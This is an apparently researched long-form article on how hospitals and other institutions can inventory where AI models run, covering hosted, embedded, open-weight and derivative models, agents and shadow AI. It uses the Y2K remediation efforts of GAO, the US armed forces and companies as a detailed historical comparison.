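# Can institutions keep track of where AI models are embedded?

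## What an inventory of AI models has to record

An inventory of AI models is a list, kept up to date, of the places where an organisation uses trained AI systems. Boards, auditors and regulators use such lists to oversee what an institution does with AI. Security staff need them to find every place a model runs when it misbehaves, its maker withdraws it or a government bans it. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), advised government contractors to list their uses of Claude, including those within other companies' software.

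Suppose a provider announces one morning that one version of its language model is unsafe, and a hospital has to say by evening where that version runs. A *model* is a trained AI system identified by its developer, name and version. A *deployment* is one place where a model is in use for a purpose, with an owner and a set of permissions. The hospital needs a list of that model's deployments, but it probably has a list of suppliers instead. Many American health-care organisations work from supplier lists that are incomplete or out of date, according to the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition.

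### How models get in, and who can see them

The easiest case to record is a direct call, in which software written by the hospital's own programmers sends requests to a *hosted model*, which runs on the computers of its provider or of a cloud company. Each request includes the model's identifier, so both the hospital and the provider can see which version is in use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the versions the company is retiring, explains how customers can export a table of their usage by model and by API key (the password that a program presents with each request). If every project has its own key, the hospital can use this table to find the owner of each project that uses a given model. If six teams share a key, it has to ask all six. A search by identifier can also miss programs, because Claude Opus 4.5 has one identifier with a date and a shorter one without, and searching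 for the dated one won't find programs that use the other.

Software that the hospital buys is harder to track. An *embedded model* works inside another product or process, and often nobody has told the user which model it is. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) describes a clinical application that depends on a second company's model, which runs on a third company's cloud platform. A fourth company processed the data for fine-tuning (further training on new material), and a fifth supplies the connection to the hospital's systems. The hospital may have a contract only with the company that sold it the application. That supplier knows which version of the model it calls. The model's provider knows that the supplier calls it, but not necessarily for which hospitals. The hospital's network team sees only the traffic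 to the supplier's servers. Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight* reports that Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for health organisations, warned in July 2026 that organisations often have little view of how suppliers update models or build them into products.

An institution can also acquire a new model without making a new purchase. In December 2025 Microsoft added a setting for Anthropic's models to the administration pages of its office software, and from 7 January 2026 it began turning those models on by default for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. A hospital in Ohio that already paid for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could acquire a second company's models without signing anything. Changes that arrive through a supplier are rarely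 more visible than this one. Microsoft documented it, gave administrators a switch, and labels Copilot's use of Claude on the screen. But the switch controls all of Anthropic's models together, so a hospital worried about one version would have to turn them all off and lose some of Copilot's features.

Anyone can download, copy and run an *open-weight model*, because its developer has published the trained parameters. The team that downloaded it knows it is there, but the developer has no customer account to consult, and once the file is on a hospital server, only a search of that server will find it. A *derivative model*, which is made from an existing model, is even harder to trace. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes how people download models from public platforms such as Hugging Face, fine-tune them, integrate them into software and redistribute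 the result. Merging two models, compressing one or training a new one on its outputs also produces a derivative. The model can get a new name at any of these steps. If the hospital has recorded only the latest name, a search for the original will find nothing, and quite possibly nobody between the person who did the fine-tuning and the ward knows which model it came from. The hospital needs to know there was an original before it can check whether the original's fault survived the fine-tuning.

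Medical equipment can also contain AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals compare it with their own equipment lists. A match shows that a device contains AI, but the hospital still has to get the model's version from the manufacturer, and a firmware update may have changed that version.

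An *agent*, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks through other software, may call other models or agents. The hospital can have an accurate entry for the agent but none for the models it uses, which may differ from one task to the next. Identifying those models would require logs of what the agent did, held by the hospital or the agent's supplier.

The remaining case is a member of staff with a chatbot account. If the account belongs to the hospital's subscription, the administrator can monitor its use through tools such as Anthropic's downloadable report, which is updated daily and shows usage by user and by model. If the account is personal, the network team may see a visit to the chatbot's website from a hospital computer, but nobody at the hospital can see its use on a phone at home. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's supplier guide doesn't cover such unapproved use, often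 called "shadow AI", and leaves staff's personal productivity tools to acceptable-use policies. The council's governance guide does include shadow AI in the inventory it recommends.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests finding AI by looking for traffic to known AI services, bursts of bandwidth that could be a large model download, programs that use unusually high processing power, and AI-related packages in the software inventory. It expects these methods together to give a "relatively complete inventory". That may be fair for oversight, but it looks optimistic for finding where a particular model version is in use, since most of these signals identify only a provider or a kind of software. One of them, Amazon's general software kit for its cloud services, will also turn up in many programs that contain no AI.

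### Two jobs for one record

People overseeing an institution's use of AI need to know what it uses, for what purpose and at what risk. For example, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a quarterly board report that gives the number of AI systems at each risk level, their spread across levels of autonomy, a summary of incidents and the state of regulatory compliance. Institutions often meet this need with an *AI register*, a list organised by purpose. An entry might read "drafts clinic letters; medium risk; owner, head of outpatients; reviewed in March". This is useful to a board member but not to someone trying to find an unsafe model version, because the entry doesn't name the model.

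To respond to an incident, an organisation needs to know where the affected model version runs, who owns each deployment, what it can do and how to stop it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, divides emergency work between providers and the organisations that run AI systems. Providers may revoke access, return to an earlier version or restrict what agents can do, while the organisations may have to contain faulty connections, disable applications and coordinate with the provider. To do their part, the organisations must know which applications to disable. A table of API keys and version numbers would work well for this, but the board would learn almost nothing from it, because a model that drafts letters and one that suggests doses would look the same.

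The means of stopping a model also differ by route, so the record has to say how each one came in.

| Route | Whom to ask first | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call to a hosted model | Owner of the API key | Revoking the key, or naming another model in the code |
| Supplier's product | The supplier | A change by the supplier, or a switch if the product has one |
| Downloaded open-weight copy | The team that runs the server | Ending the program and deleting the file |
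| Derivative model | Whoever made it | Depends on where it runs, once someone has traced its parent |
| Model on a device | Manufacturer and clinical engineers | A manual mode, or taking the device out of use |
| Agent that calls other models | The agent's owner | Halting the agent and revoking its credentials |
| Staff member's own account | The member of staff | A block on the hospital network; at home, only an instruction |

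For agents, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants the inventory to record which tools the system can reach, whether it can place orders or change records, whether anyone can reverse those actions, and how quickly a person can interrupt it. It also wants a list of the keys, service accounts and certificates that AI systems hold, which a security team would revoke first. The council also recommends that, after an incident, the hospital work out which patients the faulty model may have affected and over what period. The inventory therefore has to keep its old entries, with dates, because a list of what is running today is not enough to establish this.

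In a preliminary draft on cybersecurity and AI, the US standards agency NIST also asks organisations to inventory models, agents, programming interfaces and keys, datasets, and embedded AI integrations with their permissions, according to a summary in National Law Review. Such an inventory would record much more than a register of purposes. NIST (2026) reports that the draft, released in December 2025, drew more than 1,400 comments, and that people at its January workshop asked for help with both implementation and risk management.

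### Coverage, freshness and time to locate

Three measures describe how good an inventory is. *Coverage* is the share of real deployments that the inventory contains. *Freshness* is the share of its entries that still describe what is running. *Time to locate* is how long it takes, once someone names a model or component, to list the places where it runs.

An inventory can do well on freshness and speed but badly on coverage. If a hospital has 100 deployments and its inventory lists 40 of them, all correctly, freshness is perfect but coverage is 40%. The hospital could also produce that list in ten minutes, but a fast answer that omits 60 deployments may do more harm than a slow one, since people will act on it. Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody knows the true number of deployments. The hospital can only estimate that number by searching again with an independent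 method and counting what the inventory missed.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding these measures are. Suppose a model sits three supplier tiers away from the hospital, and each tier discloses 90% of what it uses or has heard about from the tier below. The share that reaches the hospital is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With five tiers it would be 59%. For 90% to arrive through three tiers, each would have to disclose about 96.5%. The calculation assumes that omissions at different tiers are independent. If every supplier tends to leave out the same sort of component, the losses overlap and more than 73% gets through three tiers. Either way, the hospital sees only the entries that arrive, and each supplier can truthfully say it disclosed 90% of what it knew.

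Errors from ageing compound in the same way. If 5% of the correct entries go out of date each month and nobody updates them, 0.95¹², or about 54%, are still right after a year. If both illustrations apply, the hospital's year-old list correctly describes about 39% of the models three tiers away.

An estimate that 5% of correct entries become wrong each month may be too low for hosted models. At the start of December 2025, customers could call ten Claude versions on Anthropic's own platforms. A year later, Anthropic had retired eight of them. An inventory with one entry for each of the ten, not updated since, would now be 20% correct, which is equivalent to losing about 12.5% of the remaining correct entries each month. This figure counts versions rather than deployments, so the inventory of a hospital that had mostly used the newest models would have stayed more accurate. A hospital that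 calls a model directly can easily tell when it is retired, because requests to it fail. If the hospital uses the model through a supplier's product, it may not notice that its entry has become wrong, because the product keeps working when the supplier moves to another version.

Contracts offer only limited protection against the retirement of a model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to negotiate at least 12 to 18 months' warning before a supplier discontinues an AI product. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so a supplier that builds on Claude cannot count on a year's notice for the underlying model. The council also tells hospitals to plan for retirements that their suppliers do not control. Settings can be withdrawn too. Microsoft decommissioned an older control for Anthropic's models on 1 May 2026, and instructions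 that told staff to use it in an emergency would have been useless from then on.

Time to locate also increases with the length of the supply chain. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that contracts require suppliers to report incidents within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. If a warning passes through three companies, it reaches the hospital after three days if each company takes 24 hours, or after six hours if each takes two. The hospital then still has to search its own systems.

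Institutions have tried to make lists of this kind before. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal record of the components in a piece of software and their supply-chain relationships, according to a definition quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency*. A version that also covers models and datasets is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. The SBOM idea came from manufacturing, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised it in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025). The older precedent is Y2K, the worldwide effort in the late 1990s to find programs and equipment that stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. The searchers had a fixed deadline and knew in advance what the fault looked like, but they too had to look inside suppliers' products and equipment that few people thought of as computers.

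## How organisations searched for Y2K faults

For decades, programmers had written years as two digits to save storage space. A program that assumed every year began with 19 might calculate that someone born in 1960 would be minus 60 years old in 2000, or that a bill due in 2001 was already 98 years overdue in 1999. The repair was usually simple. Programmers could widen the field to four digits, or keep two digits and add a rule, called windowing, that reads 00 to 49, for example, as 2000 to 2049.

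Finding every place that needed the repair was much harder. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, thought the problem was massive but not technically difficult. Many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for those agencies. A single system could contain hundreds of programs, some with millions of lines of code, often in obsolete languages. Before repairing a program, an organisation had to know that it existed, where its source code was and who was responsible for it.

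The best public record of one organisation's search for Y2K faults is probably the US National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a study of the US Air Force. The study explains that a computer's clock might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999, but a program that scheduled cargo could fail months earlier, as soon as it handled a date in 2000. Power engineers in Montevideo had met the same fault in the late 1960s, when they wanted to predict river levels from records that went back to 1890 but their database had room for only two digits for the year.

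Faults could also arise between two systems that each worked correctly alone. Suppose one program reads "40" as 2040 and another, with a different window, reads it as 1940. Each passes its own test, and the error appears only when one sends a date to the other. An engineer who repaired one system could therefore cause a fault in another that nobody had changed. To catch such faults, an organisation needed a list of its systems and the connections between them.

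### The five phases

GAO divided the work into five phases. During *awareness*, an agency's leaders learned what the fault could do, backed the project and appointed someone to run it. During *assessment*, staff listed the agency's systems, judged what would happen if each one failed and decided which to fix first. During *renovation*, they converted, replaced or retired those systems. During *validation*, they tested the programs, first individually and then in combination. GAO warned that this testing might take more than a year and over half of the project's resources. During *implementation*, the agency put the repaired systems into service, sometimes while still running the old ones.

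The inventory came in the assessment phase. GAO wanted each agency to record the following for every system:

- the business area or process that depended on it
- its hardware platform, programming languages and database software
- its operating system and telecommunications
- its internal and external interfaces, meaning the points where it exchanged data with other systems
- its owners
- whether the source code and documentation existed and were good enough to work from

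The agency could use this list to identify the systems it could not repair because the source code was missing, and to rank the others by their importance to the business and the date each would first fail. It also had to notify every outside organisation it exchanged data with, and write a separate plan for telephone exchanges and building equipment, which IT departments did not normally manage.

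This is a more demanding record than most AI registers. It links each component to a purpose and an owner, so a manager could use it to see which services were at risk, and a programmer could use it to find which code to open. GAO said in a 1997 report on the Defense Department's inventory that a thorough list would remain useful in the later phases, because staff could use it to find the connections between systems.

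Federal agencies were slow to finish assessment. Under GAO's timetable, renovation was to end by mid-1998, but by the end of August 1997 only half of the 24 departments and major agencies said they had completed assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the estimated federal cost of the repairs.

Once an organisation had listed a program and had its source code, it could use software to search the code for dates. These scanners helped less than their vendors promised. Staff of the MITRE Corporation, which worked on the Air Force's Y2K effort, told the Council's researchers that a scan flagged thousands of suspect lines, which somebody then had to check. The scanners also flagged two-digit years that programmers had already made safe by windowing. The people scanning the code often had to ask the people who wrote it to explain it.

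### Computers inside equipment

An *embedded system* is a computer built into equipment, such as a lift or a boiler. Some of these devices kept dates for reasons their users had never thought about. A lift might record when its next service was due and stop working if the service seemed overdue. *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K*, an article in the trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner, lists 22 kinds of equipment to check, including door locks, sprinklers, safes, cash registers and photocopiers.

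Surveyors had to walk the site and list the devices they found. The article recommends recording each device's manufacturer, name, model and serial number, and preferably its location so it could be found again. The surveyor would then add whether the device was compliant, how that had been determined, what work it needed and by when.

Organisations could have an enormous number of items to check. One official at the headquarters of Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, estimated that there were 1,000 times more items of ordinary infrastructure than of information technology. One base's inventory included the railway crossing outside the main gate and the traffic lights. A logistics group at another base spent months on its list and had to find out whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant.

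Very few of these items turned out to need work. According to the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a later chapter of the Air Force study, the Air Force may have changed up to half of the information technology on its inventory but only about 2% to 5% of the traditional infrastructure. These figures are anecdotal and come from one Air Force agency, so they give the order of magnitude at best. Many surveyors resented the job because nearly everything they wrote down was fine, but they had to check all of it to find the exceptions.

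To check a device, the surveyor could test it or rely on its maker. Testing meant setting the clock forward to see whether the device still worked, and this sometimes caused problems. When Chrysler moved the clocks forward at one of its plants, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A writer for Redmond Channel Partner was asked to reset the date on the boiler system of a large care facility, but decided the risk of permanently disabling it was too great. Testing many devices also required a special interface, or an instrumentation engineer who could read the schematics.

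A faulty device could also pass a test. Equipment often contained smaller computers inside the main one, and changing the date on the front panel would not necessarily change theirs. A tester who tried only the New Year date change would miss faults on other dates. The National Research Council's *Managing ICT Complexity* (2007), another chapter of the Air Force study, describes a circuit board whose operating system did not recognise 2000 as a leap year. Lockheed Martin, which supplied a product containing the board, determined that files created on 29 February would carry the wrong date, saw no operational effect and did not fix the fault.

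Relying on the manufacturer was safer for the boiler and produced a written record. The surveyor looked for a statement on the manufacturer's website and wrote a letter if there was none. Some manufacturers took a long time to reply and others never did. Staff at one Air Force base found that vendors would not say whether their products had Y2K faults, because they feared liability. Congress responded in October 1998 with a law that protected companies from liability for inaccurate Y2K statements made in good faith.

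Manufacturers' assurances of compliance were limited, because they had tested their own products and could not vouch for whatever a customer connected to them. They usually said this in their statements of compliance. One component maker warned that its products would not be compliant unless the rest of the customer's computer was. Manufacturers also stood to gain from declaring an old product non-compliant, because the customer might buy a new one. At Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, a two-day test produced date errors in systems already considered compliant, including commercial software.

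There was no agreed definition of "compliant". The most common American definition came from federal purchasing rules, which required products to process dates accurately from, into and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Testers could not tell from this whether a system had to give correct answers or merely keep running. Read literally, the definition covered every date from 1901 to 2100. Neither Windows nor UNIX, the most common operating systems of the time, could have met it, because Windows could not handle dates before 1980 and UNIX dates would run out in January 2038.

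### The Air Force's inventory

In March 2000 the Council's researchers visited Scott Air Force Base in Illinois, where a colonel was dealing with a roof that a construction project had left in breach of the building code. Three or more groups were involved, and it was not clear who had to fix it. Everyone could at least see the roof, whereas it was far from obvious where one of the base's computer systems was, where it began and ended, what it consisted of, or even who was using it and for what.

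The Air Force had 108 bases and no longer kept a central inventory, having dropped it when bases began to run their own systems on local servers. For Y2K, it built two databases, the All Systems Inventory and the Evaluation Database, and filled them unit by unit. Staff later added information on how systems worked together to carry out a mission.

Recording who owned each system was difficult from the start. One unit might have paid for a system and developed it with an outside company, while several others used it and another supported it. The inventory had separate fields for a sponsor, an owner and a programme office, and people had to work out for themselves what to put in each. Air Mobility Command and the Electronic Systems Center argued for months over which of them owned one piece of software.

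Owning a system meant having to fix it, so a unit could save itself work by deciding that a system belonged to someone else. The National Academies' *Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies*, the chapter on how the Air Force organised the work, quotes an overseas communications squadron that regarded 70% of its systems as outside local control and concluded that 70% of its assessment was already done. At a US base, staff kept a spreadsheet of the systems they used but did not own, and did not inventory those systems. The central owners could not make up for this from a distance, because a shared system always needed adjusting to local conditions. A base's copy of a system could therefore go unchecked even though someone was, in principle, responsible for the system.

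Some equipment never went through a process that would have recorded it. Units had government credit cards for flexible purchases, and used them to buy hardware and connect it to the network without central approval. One network manager said there was no central way of knowing what was on the network. People also wrote small programs for their own work, which were hard to check after the author had moved on. One office discovered that an old database program needed an upgrade just before the man who had written it retired. Staff who open their own chatbot accounts today leave much the same gap in an inventory. Their motive is similar to that of the Air Force users who told their technical staff that the official route was too slow.

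Names were another obstacle, because people identified systems by pet names, acronyms, codes and verbal descriptions. The centre that collected problem reports spent as much effort working out which system each report was about as it did following the reports up. The databases had a difficult interface, which led to inaccurate entries, and staff found the records hard to manage because so many users entered things in so many different ways. One major command told its units to send their information to the command instead of the centre, so that it could rework the information first.

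Organisations also had to find out which version of their software was running. The Standard Systems Group, which distributed much of the Air Force's software, knew what it had released but not what the bases had installed. Some bases had never loaded the new version and others had loaded it wrongly. At Scott, the only way to find out whether people were using a patch was to ask them. Another team received the results of a code scan for software that was two or three versions out of date. It offered to send the current version but was told not to because the money had run out.

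The Air Force dealt with this partly by restricting changes to its systems. From the second half of 1999 into 2000, anyone who wanted to alter a checked system needed a strong justification and several extra layers of approval. One software group went from more than one release a week for a critical command system to less than one change every three to four months. Its managers disliked the freeze, and some predicted a surge of delayed updates afterwards, which did not happen. The freeze protected the repairs, and it must also have kept the inventory accurate for longer than usual. A hospital that relies on a hosted AI model cannot impose a similar freeze, because the provider decides when to retire a version.

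The records began to go out of date as soon as the deadline passed. A staff member at Air Mobility Command had updated the inventory often, in many cases daily or weekly, but had made no updates since the New Year and could already see the data becoming less accurate. At a workshop in April 2000, an official from the agency that held the Evaluation Database asked whether any other office wanted it. People thought somebody should take it, but no one had the staff or money that Y2K had provided.

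Air Mobility Command's explanation was that people keep data up to date only if they have a use for it, and that asking them to gather information for its own sake wastes effort. This seems to be more than an excuse, because it fits the rest of the account. Units updated the inventory while they had a deadline to meet and generals were asking about it, and stopped when the deadline had passed and the generals no longer asked.

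A complete list of the Air Force's systems would also help an enemy choose what to attack, so some officers wanted to classify it. Classifying it would have kept it from some of the people who needed it to track versions and plan repairs.

### What the auditors found

The other armed services had similar difficulties, some of which auditors quantified. In the spring of 1998, about 20 months before the year 2000, GAO was still recommending that the Defense Department establish a comprehensive and accurate inventory of its systems, interfaces and other equipment (Nextgov, *GAO report hits DOD Y2K efforts*, 1998).

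The Army had counted 376 systems that it considered mission-critical and 19,731 others, according to Nextgov's *GAO targets Army's Year 2000 effort* (1998). Its units had also identified 1,009 interfaces that needed repair, but the Army lacked most of the detailed information it needed to oversee that work. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1998) recommended that the Army require all its components to correct their inventory databases by 30 July 1998. The Army had begun relying on those databases to report its progress well before GAO made this recommendation.

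Five full-time employees in the Navy chief information officer's office had to oversee the repair of more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 PCs and servers across five major commands, 17 shore facilities and nine operating forces, including the Marine Corps. Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998) adds that the Navy had expected to finish its assessment by June 1997 but took until December. It carried out the whole assessment without an approved management plan, which it issued the following month.

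The Defense Department's inspector general checked the mission-critical systems that the department had reported as compliant in November 1997, and estimated that almost three quarters of them had not been certified by the department's components. GAO's Joel Willemssen gave this estimate in testimony to Congress, published as *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1998). The uncertified systems were not necessarily faulty, but anyone who used the list to decide what still needed attention would have skipped them.

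Civilian agencies made similar errors. In May 1998, the Department of Agriculture reported 15 systems as compliant, although they were replacements it was still developing or had only planned. The White House budget office tracked federal progress mainly through such reports, which nobody consistently verified. According to those reports, the share of mission-critical systems that were compliant rose from 21% in May 1997 to 40% a year later. The total number of mission-critical systems fell from 7,649 to 7,336 over that year, which makes the two percentages slightly harder to compare.

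These figures all cover systems that were already on a list. They are good evidence of whether the entries were accurate, but they don't include an estimate of how many systems were missing.

### Sorting by mission

No agency expected to fix everything in time, so GAO told agencies to rank their systems by importance. They must convert or replace systems critical to their missions, should do the same for those that supported important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. Canada set 48 national priorities, in areas such as food production and income security. Willemssen complained in August 1998 that the US government had set no such priorities, and that agencies might waste time on systems that mattered little to vital services.

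The Air Force graded its systems from C1, the most critical, to C4, but the grades soon began to change with the incentives. At first, units described everything as mission-critical. Then the Office of the Secretary of Defense attached requirements and dates to that label, and many systems suddenly lost it. When money from Congress was to go to mission-critical systems first, units described them all as critical again. An AI register that sorts models by risk may face the same pressure if a high rating brings extra paperwork or funds.

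The Air Force graded its systems but then put all except a small group at the very top through much the same scrutiny. Staff applied the same process to their most critical command system as to a training CD on how to run an aerial cargo port. They knew that a cargo report giving the year as 1949 would be an obvious and harmless mistake, while an error in calculating fuel flow might not be. But senior officers, who faced questions from Congress and possible lawsuits, would not accept any risk that somebody could name. One official spent two or three days at a time answering the Pentagon's questions about C4 systems whose users were happy to go back to pencil and paper.

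The Army's figures show the more usual result of triage. In early 1998 it still had to reprogram 120 of its 376 mission-critical systems (about 32%) and 12,120 of its 19,731 other systems (about 61%). Finishing the less important systems by the end of 1999 would have meant repairing about 550 a month. This backlog was partly intended, since triage leaves those systems until last, but there were more than 50 of them for every critical one.

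It was also risky to leave low-ranked systems until later, because one that supplied dates to a critical system could pass its fault on. To rank systems properly, an organisation had to know how they were connected, and the Army largely lacked this information. Air Force staff had the same problem, because the people who knew that one system passed its data to another through a third had often left or changed jobs.

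By early 1999 Air Force planners had switched from checking an inventory of technology for risks to starting with a mission and tracing the systems it depended on. They then tested the whole chain from end to end. This revealed connections that the inventory had missed. Designing a test meant consulting many people, and even with the experts in the room, someone would discover just before the test began that a system worked differently from what they had all supposed. The method was slow and covered only the chains that someone had chosen to trace.

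Contingency plans covered everything else. GAO's 1997 guide listed 52 key processes, only two of which concerned such plans. A year later GAO published a separate guide to them, because many agencies would clearly not finish their repairs and tests in time. The Air Force already had plans for keeping its operations going, but researchers visiting the bases found that some units could not locate theirs. In most cases, the plan was to go back to pen and paper.

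## What the Y2K search missed and what it cost

Very little went wrong when the date changed. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes hundreds of computer faults, most of them quickly corrected, but no serious disruption anywhere. In Delaware, 800 slot machines read the year as 1900 and shut down. Prison doors in British Columbia and dialysis machines in Egypt also failed.

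The list is a poor guide to how many faults occurred. The committee could not verify each report or establish that Y2K had caused the fault, and it expected most organisations to repair their systems quietly. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

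### Failures that got through

A fault could survive because nobody had listed the system, because a tester had wrongly cleared it, or because the repair was bad. In several documented cases, people knew about the fault but hadn't installed the fix. The table draws on some of the committee's examples, Willemssen's testimony to Congress, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), and a GAO report on the lessons of Y2K, also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The Sheffield entry comes from Chozos's University of Glasgow thesis, *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*.

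| What failed | Effect | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome screening program, Sheffield | 158 high-risk pregnancies reported as low-risk | Staff had tested the program and wrongly cleared it |
| Card-payment software at more than 7,000 small merchants | More than 470,000 duplicate charges | The merchants had not installed an upgrade |
| Software used by American health-care providers | At least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099 | Most of the claims came from providers that had not upgraded |
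| System that accounts for nuclear material, Oak Ridge | A file transfer failed during a test | One part produced four-digit years and another expected two |
| Utility billing, Manatee County, Florida | Correct bills reached 20,000 customers a month late | Changes intended as Y2K repairs caused errors |
| Government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory | The publisher had to reprint them | A Y2K update introduced errors |
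| Welfare systems, Guam | Staff processed cases by hand | The replacements were not ready in time |
| Ground station for US intelligence satellites | The Defense Department could not process the data normally until 3 January | Not stated |
| Wind-shear warnings at eight US sites | Out of service for up to 2 hours and 12 minutes | Not stated |

None of these accounts attributes a failure to a system missing from an inventory. This is only weak evidence that the inventories were complete, because the committee gave no cause for most of its examples. For example, the Deputy Secretary of Defense said that the fault behind the satellite failure was in the ground station and that backup procedures had covered the most important work, but Willemssen does not explain why the department's checks missed the fault.

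The card-payment failure would have happened even with a perfect list. The software's vendor said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade. After the duplicate charges appeared, the card companies refused to settle payments for affected merchants until they upgraded, and more than 5,800 had done so by 19 January. The card companies could enforce the upgrade because they knew who the merchants were and controlled a service the merchants needed.

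### The screening program in Sheffield

From January 2000, a program at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield got pregnant women's ages wrong when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Hospital staff had developed the program 12 years earlier. It started with the mother's age at delivery and adjusted the risk for markers in her blood. Women whose risk was above a threshold, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, were then offered a diagnostic test.

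Within two weeks, a liaison sister at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back. She found a low-risk result for an older woman whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. When she called the laboratory, a staff member asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K, who said the testing had been done correctly. The laboratory investigated no further, and nobody recorded the call in the book for abnormal results.

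A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in the spring, eventually in writing. In May laboratory staff corrected two women's dates of birth and saw that the calculated risk did not change. Once the man who maintained the program looked at it, he found and repaired the fault in 37 minutes. Searching the records for the women affected took about another 12 hours. Chozos, who worked from the official inquiry's report, counts two births of children with Down's syndrome and two late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four births.

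An inventory would have made matters worse by listing this program as tested. The laboratory dismissed the first warning because it was confident in its Y2K work. The nurses had better evidence, because they knew roughly how many high-risk results to expect and could see that the number had fallen.

No other British hospital used the software for this purpose, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, so none could discover the fault and pass on a warning. By contrast, a warning helped an aluminium plant in Tasmania avoid millions of dollars in losses. On 31 December 1996, software at its sister plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and it shut that plant down and damaged equipment. The Tasmanian plant ran the same software, but its operators had been warned and overrode it by hand. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's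 international Y2K services, describes the case in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017).

### What the work cost

The White House budget office put federal spending at $8.34 billion. Estimates of the wider cost, most of which the Senate committee collected, differ by large amounts:

- about $100 billion for American government and business together, from the Commerce Department
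- $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion for the world, from the research firm IDC
- $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States, from the research firm Gartner
- $500 billion for the world, from a journalist at Newsweek
- $200 billion for private organisations worldwide, from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body that coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices

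There was no agreed way to count Y2K spending. Some companies replaced old systems earlier than planned, and accountants could treat the new systems as a Y2K cost or as ordinary investment. Much of the money also came from existing technology budgets.

None of these estimates separates the cost of finding systems from the cost of repairing them. Many organisations budgeted about a dollar per line of code for assessment, repair and testing combined.

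Large companies kept raising their estimates of their Y2K costs. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, listed ten examples. AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, General Motors from $400–500 million to $890 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. The ten companies' combined estimate rose 77%, from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion, counting each range at its midpoint. The committee chose these companies to show that costs were rising, so the average company's estimate may have risen less.

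The committee doesn't say why the estimates rose. It was probably because companies were still discovering what they owned. *Myths of the Year 2000* (Thomas, 1998) describes firms that could work out how much time and money they needed only as they finished their inventories. But companies may also have expected each repair to cost more. In 1996 the going rate was $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that the rate instead fell to a few cents because automated repair tools became so good.

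Federal agencies also discovered some repairs near the end of the Y2K effort. Congress had provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds in October 1998, and the chair of the President's Y2K council told GAO that this money let agencies pay for those repairs. An organisation that sets its budget before it has an inventory probably needs a similar reserve.

### The chips that rarely failed

Forecasts of how many embedded systems would fail were far too high. Even the number of devices was uncertain. The New York Review of Books reported about 50 billion chips worldwide, while a British government report put the number of embedded systems in 1996 at about 7 billion. Research in 1997 found that about 5% of embedded systems failed compliance tests, as did 50% to 80% of the more sophisticated ones.

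In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, the prediction was 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. If there were 50 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to 500,000. Most of the money had already been spent by the time this better prediction was available.

Part of the trouble was how broadly people used the word "failure". A device that did its job could still fail a test because it printed the wrong year on a report. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that people too seldom asked what a failure would do. In power and telephone networks, a failure often meant that managers would get incorrect information but service would continue.

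The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that ran its production lines. It found that 83 used dates in some way, and that 4% of those, or about three, had a fault that would matter in 2000. Kraft therefore tested roughly 280 controllers for every faulty one. Grading them by importance would not have reduced the testing, because Kraft had classed all 832 as mission-critical. If a controller failed, the company would have to stop the process or destroy food that might be unsafe.

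To decide where to look first, an organisation needs to know how likely a fault is as well as how much harm it would do. Kraft could have left about 90% of its controllers alone if it had known in advance which ones used dates. Suppliers could sometimes have provided this information, but Thomas describes some that refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to buy upgrades. By 1997 most audit firms were telling clients to get their critical equipment certified, and customers who needed a certificate quickly were in a weak position to argue.

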